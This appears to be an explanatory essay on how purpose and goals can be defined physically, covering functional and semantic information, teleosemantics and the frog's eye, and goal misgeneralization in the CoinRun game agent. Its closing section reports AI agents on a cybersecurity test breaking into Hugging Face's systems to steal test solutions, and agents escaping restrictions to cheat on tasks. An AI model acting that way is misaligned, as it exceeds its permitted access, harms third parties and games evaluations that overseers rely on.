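People with different educations disagree more about whether natural things have a purpose. Young children, and adults with little Western schooling, tend to accept statements such as "rainclouds are for giving animals water". According to the theory of promiscuous teleology, they mistakenly think that somebody designed nature, and education corrects the mistake.

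ojalehto, Waxman and Medin, in *Teleological reasoning about nature* (2013), doubt this. Infants already distinguish animals from artefacts, so it would be odd if schoolchildren confused them. And many Indigenous people who accept such statements know far more about the natural world than most Western adults do. ojalehto and colleagues propose that the statements describe relationships, as seen by one of the living things involved. "Trees are homes for birds" is true from a bird's point of view, whether or not anyone designed trees. Among the Itza' Maya of Guatemala, people readily explain that animals help plants by spreading their seeds. Menominee people in Wisconsin may say that porcupines kill trees by stripping their bark but help the forest by letting light reach the ground.

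If this interpretation is right, a thing can have several purposes at once, one for each living thing that depends on it, and none of them has to explain why the thing exists. ojalehto and colleagues cite some studies that fit their view, such as one in which preschool children explained why birds go up in trees by mentioning nests, insects and feeding chicks. They present the rest as predictions to test. Their account is a problem for the first step of Wentworth's method, because someone who says trees are for birds in this sense isn't modelling trees as optimised for birds. Physically, the statement would describe a present dependence between two organisms, which an ecologist could measure by removing the trees and counting the birds.

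## An RNA molecule and a foraging cell: function and meaning measured in bits

Biochemists can sometimes measure how rare a useful molecule is, although nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program that describes a heron. RNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide, and their order determines how the chain folds. Some chains fold into a shape that binds a particular target molecule. A laboratory can make a vast number of chains with random sequences, pick out the ones that bind the target, and estimate how rare they are.

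The biochemist Jack Szostak and his co-workers introduced a measure for such cases called functional information. Let *E* be how well a molecule performs a chosen task, such as how tightly it binds the target, and let *F*(*E*) be the fraction of all possible molecules that perform the task at least that well. The functional information is

*I*(*E*) = −log₂ *F*(*E*).

If 1 random sequence in 10¹¹ binds the target, binding corresponds to about 36.5 bits, and a sample of 10¹³ random sequences should contain about 100 that bind. If only 1 in 1,000 of the sequences that bind does so very tightly, tight binding corresponds to about 46.5 bits.

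A chain's length limits its functional information. A chain of *n* nucleotides has 4ⁿ possible sequences, so it can carry at most 2*n* bits. Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, give the example of a 10-nucleotide chain, which can carry at most 20 bits. A task that only 1 chain in 10¹¹ can perform therefore needs at least 19 nucleotides. Wong and colleagues think this matters for the origin of life. If some of the first useful molecules needed only a few nucleotides, every possible chain of that length was probably present in one place, so the useful ones would have appeared without luck.

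The formula is the same as Eliezer Yudkowsky's for optimisation power. Molecules replace outcomes, performance at the task replaces the preference ranking, and the baseline is a pool in which every sequence is equally likely. Researchers can estimate the fraction for RNA by sampling, but for a heart they would need to know how well every possible arrangement of its matter would pump. Wong and colleagues concede that such calculations aren't currently feasible for most complex evolving systems.

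The experimenter still has to name the task. An enzyme has a lot of functional information for the reaction it speeds up and almost none for most other reactions. Wong and colleagues reply that this doesn't make the measure subjective, because we can specify the task and the environment objectively. They are right about the calculation, since two laboratories that agree on a task should get the same number. But they would also get a number for almost any other task, so the measure, like Yudkowsky's, doesn't determine which task the thing is for. It doesn't allow for malfunction either, since a chain that has lost its ability to bind scores zero, just like one that never had it.

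### A law of increasing function

Wong and colleagues propose, as a law of nature, that a system's functional information will increase if many different configurations of the system undergo selection for one or more functions. They want the law to cover stars and minerals as well as living things. Stars began with little more than hydrogen and helium and have produced more than 100 elements. About 20 minerals condensed around the first mineral-forming stars, and Earth now has more than 5,900. In each case, many parts combine in many ways, and some combinations last longer than others.

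Wong and colleagues extend selection beyond life by counting anything that lasts a long time as selected. They also call any process a function if it affects the system or its surroundings. By that standard, thumping is a function of the heart, because it shakes the chest. Pumping differs from thumping, on their account, because it helps the animal persist, so selection favours it.

It is hard to see how the law could be false. Suppose a pool contains 1,024 sequences, no two of which bind equally well, and in each round a chemist throws away the worse half. The worst remaining sequence has 1 bit of functional information after one round, 2 bits after two, and 10 bits when only one sequence is left. This is arithmetic and would hold under any laws of physics. We would learn something about our universe from the law if it predicted when selection occurs and how long it continues. Wong and colleagues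 instead give conditions, writing that functional information rises only if new configurations become possible or selection becomes more demanding, and that evolution stops when a star explodes or a planet freezes. If someone found a system whose functional information was falling, a defender of the law could conclude that selection for that function had stopped.

Selection can also continue without improving performance on any fixed scale. When predators look for whichever colour of insect is more common, selection favours the rarer colour, and the law doesn't apply unless we describe the function as something like being rare.

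Wong and colleagues propose a test on Saturn's moon Titan. Sunlight breaks up methane in Titan's atmosphere, producing hydrogen and larger organic molecules. Without fresh methane, the atmosphere could stay as it is for only about 30 million years. Measurements by the *Cassini* and *Huygens* spacecraft also imply that hydrogen unexpectedly disappears at the surface. Wong and colleagues suggest that acetylene on the ground turns into graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Graphene absorbs hydrogen well, and the stored hydrogen could react with other molecules to make new methane. Few arrangements of carbon atoms store hydrogen this well, so graphene would have a lot of functional information for storing hydrogen. NASA's *Dragonfly* mission, a rotorcraft that will sample Titan's surface, could look for graphene there.

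They admit that the graphene is speculative. Finding it would be weaker evidence for the law than they suggest, because it would still be unclear what had selected the graphene for storing hydrogen. The new methane would spread through the atmosphere and supply the raw material for every organic solid on Titan, including those that store no hydrogen.

### What a cell needs to know

Functional information measures performance at a task that somebody has chosen. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) tried to take the standard from the physical system itself, using its continued existence. They use this standard to distinguish information that means something to the system from mere correlation.

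Two things are correlated if knowing the state of one reduces our uncertainty about the state of the other. Mutual information measures this reduction in bits. A bacterium's state may be correlated with the direction of food, and also with many facts that make no difference to its survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define semantic information as the part of the correlation that a system needs to keep existing. The calculation has four steps.

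1. Divide the world into a system and its environment, and choose a period of time and the probabilities of the starting states.
2. Choose a viability function, which measures how far the system still exists at the end of the period.
3. Calculate the system's viability at the end, then repeat the calculation with some or all of the correlation scrambled.
4. Find the scrambling that removes the most correlation without changing viability. The correlation that remains is the semantic information.

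Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy as the viability function. Entropy is low when a system's possible states are concentrated in a small part of its state space, and a living thing has to stay in a very small part. According to an estimate they cite, only about one in 2 to the power of 46 million possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium is a living bacterium. A bacterium whose state could be almost anywhere in its state space is therefore almost certainly dead.

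A toy cell illustrates the steps. Suppose food is equally likely to be on the cell's left or right, and a molecule in the cell is in one state if the food is on the left and another if it is on the right. The cell then has 1 bit of information about where the food is. It swims to the side the molecule indicates, and it lives if it finds food and dies if it doesn't. Suppose also that a living cell's contents have 2¹⁰ equally likely arrangements and a dead cell's have 2²⁰ different ones.

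With its information intact, the cell always lives. Its entropy is 10 bits, so its viability is −10. To scramble the information, we give each cell a molecule in a random state. Half the cells now die, and the entropy rises to 16 bits. One bit is for whether the cell is alive, and the other 15 are for the arrangement of its contents, averaged over 10 bits for a live cell and 20 for a dead one. Viability falls to −16, so the information was worth 6 bits of viability.

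| What the cell does with its information | Viability | Viability after scrambling | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swims towards the food | −10 | −16 | 6 bits |
| Ignores it and picks a side at random | −16 | −16 | 0 bits |
| Swims away from the food | −20 | −16 | −4 bits |

The cell in the last row would do better if it had no information about its environment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert compare it to a mutant bacterium that swims away from food it senses, and they regard the negative value as a form of misrepresentation. Their account therefore has a standard that a system can fail to meet, unlike functional information.

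The last step separates useful from useless information. In one example, a system has 1 bit about which of two places holds food and 1,000 bits about other things. Scrambling those 1,000 bits wouldn't lower its viability, so only 1 of the 1,001 bits is semantic. In a simulation with five places in a row, the agent starts in the middle knowing exactly where the food is, which takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. It can eat food no more than one place away, so it needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in the middle three places, which takes about 1.37 bits.

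Semantic information doesn't depend on the system's history. Kolchinsky and Wolpert intended this, so that their measure would also apply to artificial organisms and to things that never evolved. Donald Davidson's Swampman, who formed by chance, would have semantic information about his surroundings as soon as he could use it to stay alive.

### Foragers with faulty sensors

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to simulated animals looking for food. A forager moves at a constant speed, burns fuel from a tank and dies when the tank is empty. It turns towards food it detects within 4 units and collects it when it comes within 1 unit. Each item refills a tenth of the tank. Viability here is the forager's expected lifetime rather than its entropy.

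The researchers scrambled the information by adding noise to the sensor, so the forager set off at a random angle within some range around the right direction. If the possible directions cover a fraction *η* of the full circle, each sighting of food provides log₂(1/*η*) bits. The researchers tried 200 levels of noise and simulated 10,000 lives at each.

Moderate sensor noise made almost no difference to survival. Food at the edge of the forager's range is 4 units away, and the forager collects anything within 1 unit of its path, so it always reaches the food if its aim is off by less than 14.5 degrees to either side. That range is about 8% of the circle, or 3.6 bits. Foragers that got at least this much information survived for about as long as 15 full tanks would last, and those that got less died sooner. A forager whose sensor gives no information still runs into some food by chance, and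 Sowinski and colleagues' formula for this case predicts that it survives for about 0.83 of the time a full tank lasts.

Only about 3.6 bits per sighting matter, although a perfect sensor would provide an unlimited number, since a direction can be specified ever more exactly. This threshold doesn't depend on the forager's speed or how fast it burns fuel, and it stayed the same when foragers had other ways of searching. It does depend on how far they can see. By the same geometry, a forager that noticed food 8 units away would have to aim to within about 7 degrees, which takes 4.6 bits.

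Scrambling matters because correlation alone can mislead. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) treats a planet's whole population of daisies, which affects conditions on the planet, as the agent. Viability changed sharply when the correlation between daisies and planet was about half and about three quarters of its 4.64-bit maximum. The paper doesn't claim that these are true semantic thresholds, because establishing that would take a full set of scrambling experiments. Without them, we can't rule out that the daisies' thriving caused the strong correlation rather than resulting from it.

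### Who chose survival?

Sowinski and colleagues describe viability as coming from within the system, unlike a utility function that somebody imposes. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025) agree in *The Physics of Life*, saying that viability emerges from the dynamics of the agent and its environment, for example from whether the agent falls into an irreversible state like death. Kolchinsky is an author of both papers, but in 2018 he and Wolpert emphasised that the scientist chooses the viability function. They defended the choice on the grounds that it applies to any physical system and that an agent must usually survive to achieve anything else.

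A robot vacuum cleaner shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose we count running out of charge as the robot's death. Over a few hours, information about where its charging dock is helps it survive, but information about where the dirt is doesn't, so the dirt is meaningless to the robot even though it is a machine for cleaning floors. Over several years, information about dirt would become semantic, because the owner would throw away a robot that never found any. Under this account, the robot's derived purpose counts only as far as its survival depends on it.

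Entropy has problems of its own as a measure of viability. A cell that freezes solid may have lower entropy than a living one, in which case it would score as more viable. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so a person who turned into a rhinoceros might lose no viability by this measure. We could instead measure the probability that the system is in a state where it can maintain itself. But then we would have to list those states, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert call an incredibly challenging problem even for *E. coli*.

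### Rocks, sandcastles and salmon

A rock can outlast any animal, so persistence alone isn't enough to give a thing a goal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's account distinguishes rocks from animals by whether their persistence depends on information about their surroundings. If we swap rocks between fields, they are just as intact a year later, so their persistence doesn't depend on information about where they are. The same is true of a hurricane if we move it to another patch of warm ocean for an hour. But if we move a bird that has hidden its food for the winter to a random forest, it can't find its stores and is more likely to die.

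The hurricane passes only because the new patch of ocean is also warm. A beach shows what can happen if we choose the environments less carefully. Suppose half the patches of sand lie above the high-tide line and have sandcastles on them, while the other half lie below it and are flat. Whether a patch has a castle is perfectly correlated with its position, which gives 1 bit of mutual information. If we scramble the correlation by putting castles on a random half of the patches, the next tide washes away half the castles. The correlation helped the castles last, so by the definition a sandcastle has 1 bit of semantic information about the tide.

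A second version of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure avoids this result. It counts only information that the system picks up over time. They measure this by how much the environment's present state improves a prediction of the system's next state when we already know the system's present state. If we know that a patch has a castle, we already know that the patch is above the tide line, so learning its position doesn't improve the prediction and the sandcastle scores zero. The bird still has semantic information if the period begins before it hides the food, because it has to observe where the hiding places are.

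Both versions of semantic information leave out much of what keeps an animal alive. A tortoise's shell protects it from predators without carrying any information about them. If function means helping an organism survive, semantic information covers functions such as sensing and remembering, but not protection, and mostly not pumping blood.

Salmon that die after breeding pose the opposite problem to rocks. A salmon remembers the river where it hatched and returns there to breed. Suppose that scrambling this memory would keep the salmon at sea and let it live longer. The memory then has a negative value, as with the cell that swims away from food, even though its purpose seems to be to help the salmon find the river.

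Bartlett and colleagues list growth and replication alongside viability as goals of living things. They also describe a related measure that suits salmon better, in which the value of information is how much faster a population can grow by using it. Suppose a plant can make seeds for wet years or seeds for dry years, and both kinds of year are equally likely. In the right kind of year, each seed leaves four seeds, and in the wrong kind it leaves none. Without a forecast, the best policy is to make half of each, and the population doubles every year. With a perfect forecast, the plants make only the right kind, and the population quadruples every year. The forecast provides 1 bit of information a year and adds one doubling a year.

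By this measure, a salmon's memory of its river is valuable, but the system that benefits is now a population rather than a fish. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that we might choose the system, timescale and starting probabilities objectively, by finding the ones that give the most semantic information. In principle, this could identify the agents in a physical description that doesn't label them. They left the search for future work, and it would still need a viability function.

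### A shell that rebuilds itself

Living cells are too complicated to show how little is needed for original purpose. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon proposed a much simpler candidate, a hypothetical set of molecules he calls an autogen. It contains two catalysts that each speed up production of the other. Their reactions also produce molecules that assemble themselves into a closed shell, as the proteins of a virus do, and the shell tends to trap the catalysts inside. If the shell cracks, the catalysts spill out and, if raw materials are nearby, make more of each other and more shell molecules. A new shell then closes around them.

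Neither process would last on its own, because the catalysts would drift apart and the shell molecules would run out. Together, each maintains the conditions that the other needs. The organisational account requires this kind of loop, so it is natural to say that the shell is for keeping the catalysts together.

An autogen recovers from damage much as a ball rolls back to the bottom of a valley, except that the valley doesn't depend on the ball. The autogen's recovery depends on catalysts and shells that earlier recoveries produced. An intact autogen is harder to tell from a rock, because it does nothing until something breaks it.

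The simplest autogen also has no information about its surroundings, since its shell is as likely to break in barren water as in water full of raw materials. Suppose the raw materials stick to the shell and weaken it, so that it tends to break where the catalysts can rebuild it. If we scrambled this correlation, more shells would open in barren water and fewer autogens would recover, so this autogen would have semantic information by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition.

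Researchers disagree about whether an autogen would be interpreting anything. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) report in *A Matter of Time* that Deacon credits autogens with a minimal ability to interpret, while the theorist Howard Pattee argues that a physical link between a symbol and an action has to exist first. López-Díaz and Gershenson consider the autogen a plausible forerunner of systems that use signs.

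The present-day and historical accounts of function also differ on autogens. The first autogen might form by chance, as the swamp heart did. Its shell would then keep the catalysts together but have no selected-effect function. If some broken autogens rebuilt themselves as two, and did so more reliably with some kinds of shell than with others, later shells could acquire a selected-effect function while working the same way as the first.

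### Goals as staying alive

López-Díaz and Gershenson use viability to define goal-directedness as "viability-biased maintenance". A system is goal-directed if it maintains or reaches the kind of organisation that keeps it viable. They reject definitions that only require a system to persist or return to a preferred state, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all do that. For them, it matters where a system's standard comes from. A user sets the thermostat's, while a cell's comes from what it needs to keep producing itself.

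They distinguish goal-directedness from autonomy and agency. An autonomous system rebuilds the parts that control its own processes, and an agent also adjusts how it interacts with its environment in anticipation of what may happen. To see what each requires, they remove relations one at a time from a diagram of a cell that manufactures itself. Without sensing and response, the cell can still rebuild itself but can't adapt its behaviour to its surroundings. Without separate instructions such as genes, it can influence its own future only through the chemistry of its materials. Removing more relations leaves a loop of two processes that resembles the autogen. If they break this loop, selection can still preserve the pattern, but the system no longer maintains itself. The last diagram is a single reaction that turns one substance into another.

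López-Díaz and Gershenson stress that this is not a history of how life developed, and that only experiments can show whether a real system matches a diagram. The method specifies which relations a researcher should look for and interrupt, but unlike semantic information, it doesn't give a number for how goal-directed a system is.

Its standard is also less definite than it seems. They write that a part is functional if it helps to maintain or reproduce the organisation that makes its activity possible. The word "reproduce" lets them count a salmon's sex organs as functional. But maintaining and reproducing conflict in a salmon, which swims home to breed and then dies, when it might have maintained its own organisation for longer by staying at sea. To say that the salmon's goal is to breed, we need a reason to put reproduction first, and viability doesn't provide one.

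## The frog's fly and the game agent's coin: which goal it is

A salmon has to behave differently to breed than to stay alive, so its behaviour gives us some evidence about which is its goal. In other cases, the same behaviour nearly always serves all the candidate goals. In a pond, nearly every small, dark, moving thing that a frog snaps at is an insect, and nearly every insect is food. Even if we grant that the snap has a purpose, watching the frog in its pond won't tell us whether that purpose is to catch flies, food or small, dark, moving things.

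### What the frog's eye responds to

A frog will starve if the food around it doesn't move. It will leap at anything the size of an insect or a worm that moves like one, including a bit of meat on a string. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) investigates how much of this selection happens in the eye.

They recorded signals from single fibres of the optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain. The frog lay still on a cork platform, facing the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across. They moved various objects around the inner surface by attaching small magnets to them and sliding a large magnet over the outside.

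They found four kinds of fibre. One responds to sharp edges that stay in view, one to small objects with a convex outline, one to moving edges and one to a general dimming of the light. The second kind, the convexity detectors, interested them most. Each responds only to things in its own patch of the frog's view. When the researchers moved a dark square 8 degrees wide into a patch about 7 degrees wide, the fibre responded well if a corner entered first but didn't respond if a straight side did. It responded most strongly to an object about half as wide as the patch.

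They also waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye, and a convexity detector stayed silent. When they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, the detector responded strongly. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together, the detector stayed silent again.

Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", in a passage that Active Archives' *A system for detecting an accessible bug* reproduces. But the fibres respond to any small dark object that moves in the right way, so using that name favours one description of what they are for. That choice affects which of the frog's snaps count as mistakes.

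| What the frog snaps at | If the snap is for catching flies | If it is for catching food | If it is for catching small dark moving things |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Success | Success | Success |
| An edible beetle | Mistake | Success | Success |
| A pellet on a thread | Mistake | Mistake | Success |

### How a thought can be wrong

Philosophers argue about the frog because they want to know what makes a brain state about one thing rather than another. On one simple theory, a mental state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The paper caused the person's "cat" state, so under this theory the state represents paper as well as cats, and neither this case nor any other would count as a mistake.

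Teleosemantics avoids this by basing meaning on function. A state represents what it is supposed to respond to, or what it is supposed to guide behaviour towards, in the same sense that a heart is supposed to pump. If paper causes a "cat" state, that is then an error, just as a heart's failure to pump is a malfunction. Most versions rely on selected-effect function, so they imply that Swampman has no thoughts about anything.

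The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that selection can't determine whether the frog's goal is to catch flies or to catch small dark moving things. If the two always occur together in the frog's pond, snapping at one is exactly as useful as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that the goal depends on which effect caused the selection, just as the heart's function is to pump and not to thump because hearts were selected for pumping.

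This reply does exclude "fly". A beetle with the same nutrients would have fed the frog's ancestors just as well, so it made no difference that their prey were flies. But it doesn't choose between "food" and "small dark moving thing". Suppose a meal is worth *b* to a frog, each snap costs *c*, and a fraction *q* of the small dark moving things in the pond are food. The average gain from a snap is then

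*qb* − *c*.

If the frog's eye didn't respond to small dark moving things, the frog would never snap and would gain nothing. If those things contained no nutrients, *b* would be zero and every snap would be a loss. The advantage disappears in both cases, so the eye's response and the nutrients both helped to cause selection for snapping.

Karen Neander describes a similar chain of effects in antelopes. A gene might change the shape of haemoglobin so that the blood takes up more oxygen. This lets the antelope graze on higher ground, where richer pasture improves its chance of surviving. Selection favoured the gene because of all these effects.

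Another example, from the philosopher Fred Dretske, is bacteria that can't tolerate oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, which guide them down into mud where there is little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up towards the surface and die. The tiny magnets have then failed if they are for finding mud with little oxygen, but they have worked if they are for following the local magnetic field.

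### Food or small dark things?

Ruth Millikan says that the frog's signal means "frog food". She looks at the part of the animal that uses the signal, here the system that catches prey, and asks what had to be true for that system to help the frog's ancestors. It fed them only when there was food where they snapped, so on her account a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

On her account, the signal doesn't have to be reliable. By the formula above, selection favours snapping whenever *q* is greater than *c*/*b*. If a meal raises the frog's fitness 20 times as much as a snap lowers it, selection will still favour snapping when the signal is wrong in 18 cases out of 20.

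Critics reply that a successful meal depended on other conditions too. An infected fly might have killed the frog, and so might a nearby crow. By Millikan's reasoning, the signal from the frog's eye would seem to mean "food that isn't infected, with no crow nearby", which is implausible.

Paul Pietroski invented a creature to make a similar point. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation puts some of them in a new brain state whenever they see red. They enjoy this state, so each morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. The climb happens to take them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's account, the brain state means something like "fewer snorf this way". But if we planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would join them. Millikan accepts this result, because she distinguishes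 what a state represents from what triggers it. She points out that a tortoise can presumably think of something as food although it can't see nutritional value.

Neander says that the frog's signal means "small, dark, moving thing". She looks at the part that produces the signal, which is the visual system. Selection could only favour responses that this system had, and it can't detect nutrients, so it can't have been selected for responding to them. For the same reason, she would say that the kimu's brain state means "red".

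On Neander's account, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly, but errors are still possible. Frogs with damage to the thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs, which are neither small nor insect-like.

Millikan and Neander could agree on every physical fact about the frog, including what its fibres respond to, what fed its ancestors and why snapping spread. But they choose different links in the same causal chain, partly because they want to explain different things. Neander argues that scientists need her answer to explain how frogs see, while Millikan's explains how catching prey came to benefit the frog. We could accept both by dividing the snap into parts, so that the eye is for detecting small dark moving things and the tongue is for bringing in food. The eye then does its job even when the frog swallows a pellet, though the snap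 as a whole fails.

Nicholas Agar combines the answers differently and says the signal means "small, dark, moving food". Daniel Dennett thinks there is no deep fact here either, and that the indeterminacy is harmless. David Papineau, who, like Millikan, developed an early version of teleosemantics, agrees with Dennett about animals that don't have separate beliefs and desires.

Indeterminacy is harder to accept for human thoughts, since people can obviously tell the thought of a fly from the thought of a black dot. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* says the problem is a leading reason people came to think the whole project of explaining meaning in natural terms may fail. The philosopher Frances Egan says in a comment on The Brains Blog's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* that no existing natural theory picks out contents as precise as the ones we take thoughts to have.

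One solution is to let the choice of description depend on what the person giving it needs to explain. Neander (2015), in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, doubts that this position is stable. She argues that its defenders, if pressed, are likely to end up saying that meaning is non-physical, that it doesn't exist, or that natural facts determine it after all.

Abram Demski, who suggested the bottle cap example, thinks a symbol means whatever it has been optimised to reflect accurately. This explains why a map is about a town but not the reverse. The two carry equal information about each other, but somebody adjusted the map to fit the town. The optimiser doesn't need a mind, so it can be natural selection.

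Demski's idea suggests a test for the frog. Suppose a mutation made the convexity detectors ignore pellets. They would become worse at tracking small dark moving things and better at tracking food, and in a pond with many pellets the mutation would probably spread. Selection therefore favours a signal that tracks food, which supports Millikan's answer over Neander's. But a mutation that made the detectors ignore infected flies would probably spread too, so the test is open to the same objection about infections and crows.

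### A coin at the end of every level

Engineers who train an AI agent know exactly what they rewarded, whereas nobody knows exactly what was selected for in the frog's ancestors. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that knowing the reward is not enough to determine what the agent ends up pursuing.

They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was a neural network that took the screen image as input and selected the character's moves. Training made moves more likely if they led to the only reward, 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels where the coin could be anywhere the character could reach. The agent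 still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

The success rate alone can be misleading, because a character that runs through a level will sometimes hit the coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the agent's small lead may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. One picture in the paper shows the agent jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin is in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues compared their trained agent with one that treats the coin as invisible. The trained agent missed the coin less often, so it may not have ignored the coin completely.

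When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the tests, and placing more coins at random helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that in another replication, spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

We can see why by comparing two hypotheses, that the agent seeks the coin and that it runs to the right. Both predict the same behaviour in the original training levels, so even a million of those levels would give an observer no reason to prefer one. If, when the coin is somewhere else, a coin-seeker would get it 90% of the time and a right-runner would hit it by accident 50% of the time, each miss is five times as likely for the right-runner (50% against 10%). Three misses in a row would then favour the right-runner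 hypothesis by a factor of 125.

"It runs to the right" is only one description of what the agent learned. The agent might instead have been heading for a tall, left-facing wall, since every training level ended in one. Langosco and colleagues ran further tests, which favoured running right. They also found that the agent's two components had learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor, which chose the moves, had learned a direction, and the critic, which predicted future reward, had learned a location.

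In another of their experiments, the agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. They then put it in a maze with a red line and a yellow gem, and it usually went to the gem (in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those in which it had to cross the red line on the way). Nothing in its training had distinguished "yellow thing" from "line" as the goal. But the trained network already tended to choose the gem, and that tendency was a fact about its present state. Researchers can copy a network and test it in as many situations as they like, which they can't do with a frog.

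The philosophers' answers about the frog also apply to the coin. Training strengthened the habit of running right because it led to the coin, so on a view like Millikan's, an agent that runs past the coin has made a mistake. On a view like Neander's, the answer depends on which features of the screen the network learned to respond to. If it responds to open space on the right, it is working normally. Langosco and colleagues avoid choosing by using two terms. The "intended objective" is the one the engineers rewarded, and the "behavioral objective" is the one the agent appears to pursue, which is the one needed to predict what it will do.

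### A different goal or a bad planner?

Perhaps the coin is the agent's goal, but the agent is very bad at getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can never rule out this kind of explanation.

They divide an agent into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function *R* gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner takes a reward function and produces a policy, and it contains all of the agent's skill, biases and blunders. An observer sees only the policy and has to work out the reward function and the planner from it.

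Suppose an agent has just passed a coin and can run on or turn back, and it always runs on. Each row of the table explains this behavior equally well.

| Planner | Reward for running on | Reward for turning back |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Chooses the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Runs on whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |
| Runs on whatever the rewards are | 0 | 1 |

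The first agent is perfectly rational and wants to run on. The second is perfectly perverse and runs on even though it wants not to. The third is indifferent, and the fourth wants the coin but always runs on out of habit.

The first three rows illustrate constructions that work for any policy. For the first, we give a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else. For the second, we reverse the sign of every reward and make the planner choose the worst option. For the third, we build the policy into the planner and set every reward to zero. The fourth row illustrates more broadly that any policy can be paired with any reward function, because a planner can ignore the rewards and produce that policy.

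Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, if simplicity is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description. Suppose the shortest description of the agent's policy takes 1,000 bits, and turning a policy into any one of the first three explanations takes 20 more. Each of these explanations then takes at most 1,020 bits. Any other explanation also has to reproduce the policy. If it takes 20 bits to say "apply this planner to this reward function", no explanation can be shorter than 980 bits, since otherwise we could use it to describe the policy in fewer than 1,000. So no explanation can be more than 40 bits shorter than any of those three.

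A sensible explanation of a person would probably be longer, because it would describe the person's aims and biases separately. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes more bits than restating the behaviour. Even if we found such an explanation, we could reverse the signs of both the rewards and the planner for a few extra bits and get another in which the person wants the exact opposite. These results depend on the choice of reference machine. Armstrong and Mindermann claim only that they hold for reasonable machines, and admit that nobody has settled what "reasonable" means here.

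Their result also limits John Wentworth's proposal that a thing has a purpose if its shortest description is a program that maximises an objective. A program that minimises the negative of the objective is about as short. For a jigsaw this is only a change of notation, but a machine that tries to help people by working out what they want would work against them if it reversed the signs.

#### More environments, interventions and internal evidence

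Watching the agent in more environments doesn't remove the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. Each new situation adds one more entry to the reward function in the first explanation, and we can adjust the perverse and indifferent explanations just as easily. If we knew that the agent was perfectly rational, enough different environments would let us learn its reward function, apart from harmless changes such as doubling every reward.

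Interventions such as moving the coin help more, but only if we also assume something about the planner. The perverse planner is consistent with the result of a moved-coin test, as it is with any other behaviour. In practice, we rule it out by judging what the agent is competent to do. An agent that can jump over a pit to reach the end of the level could presumably also stop at a coin. Langosco and colleagues build this judgement into their definition, which requires the agent to keep acting capably when it pursues the wrong goal. The assumption is reasonable for CoinRun but less so for people, who can be very good at one thing and irrational about another.

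The theorem is only about policies, so it doesn't cover evidence from inside the agent. Two programs can behave identically even though one compares a number for each action and the other looks its actions up in a table. An engineer can tell them apart by reading the code, and so identify the indifferent planner. But if we reversed the sign of every number in the first program and made it choose the smallest, it would act the same way, so we can't tell from the numbers alone whether they measure reward or penalty. A trained agent's history can help, because training made actions more common when reward followed them. This gives us a reason to say that the agent's purpose was to get the reward.

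Even then, someone has to decide which internal facts count. In the CoinRun agent, the critic predicts reward, so its outputs are a natural place to look for the agent's goal, but the actor had learned something else. Similarly, Lettvin and colleagues had excellent internal evidence about what the fibres in the frog's optic nerve respond to, but philosophers still disagree about what the response is for.

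Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about goals or planning, which observation can't supply. They note that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, and infer that people must already share some of these assumptions. A definition of goals in terms of behaviour therefore has to include a rule for separating a system's goals from how well it pursues them.

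### What OpenAI's agents were after

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI at first reported that the agents did this to steal solutions to the test. The article adds that Anthropic had reported similar incidents in which agents escaped their restrictions to cheat on tasks, and that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had documented dozens more across the major AI companies.

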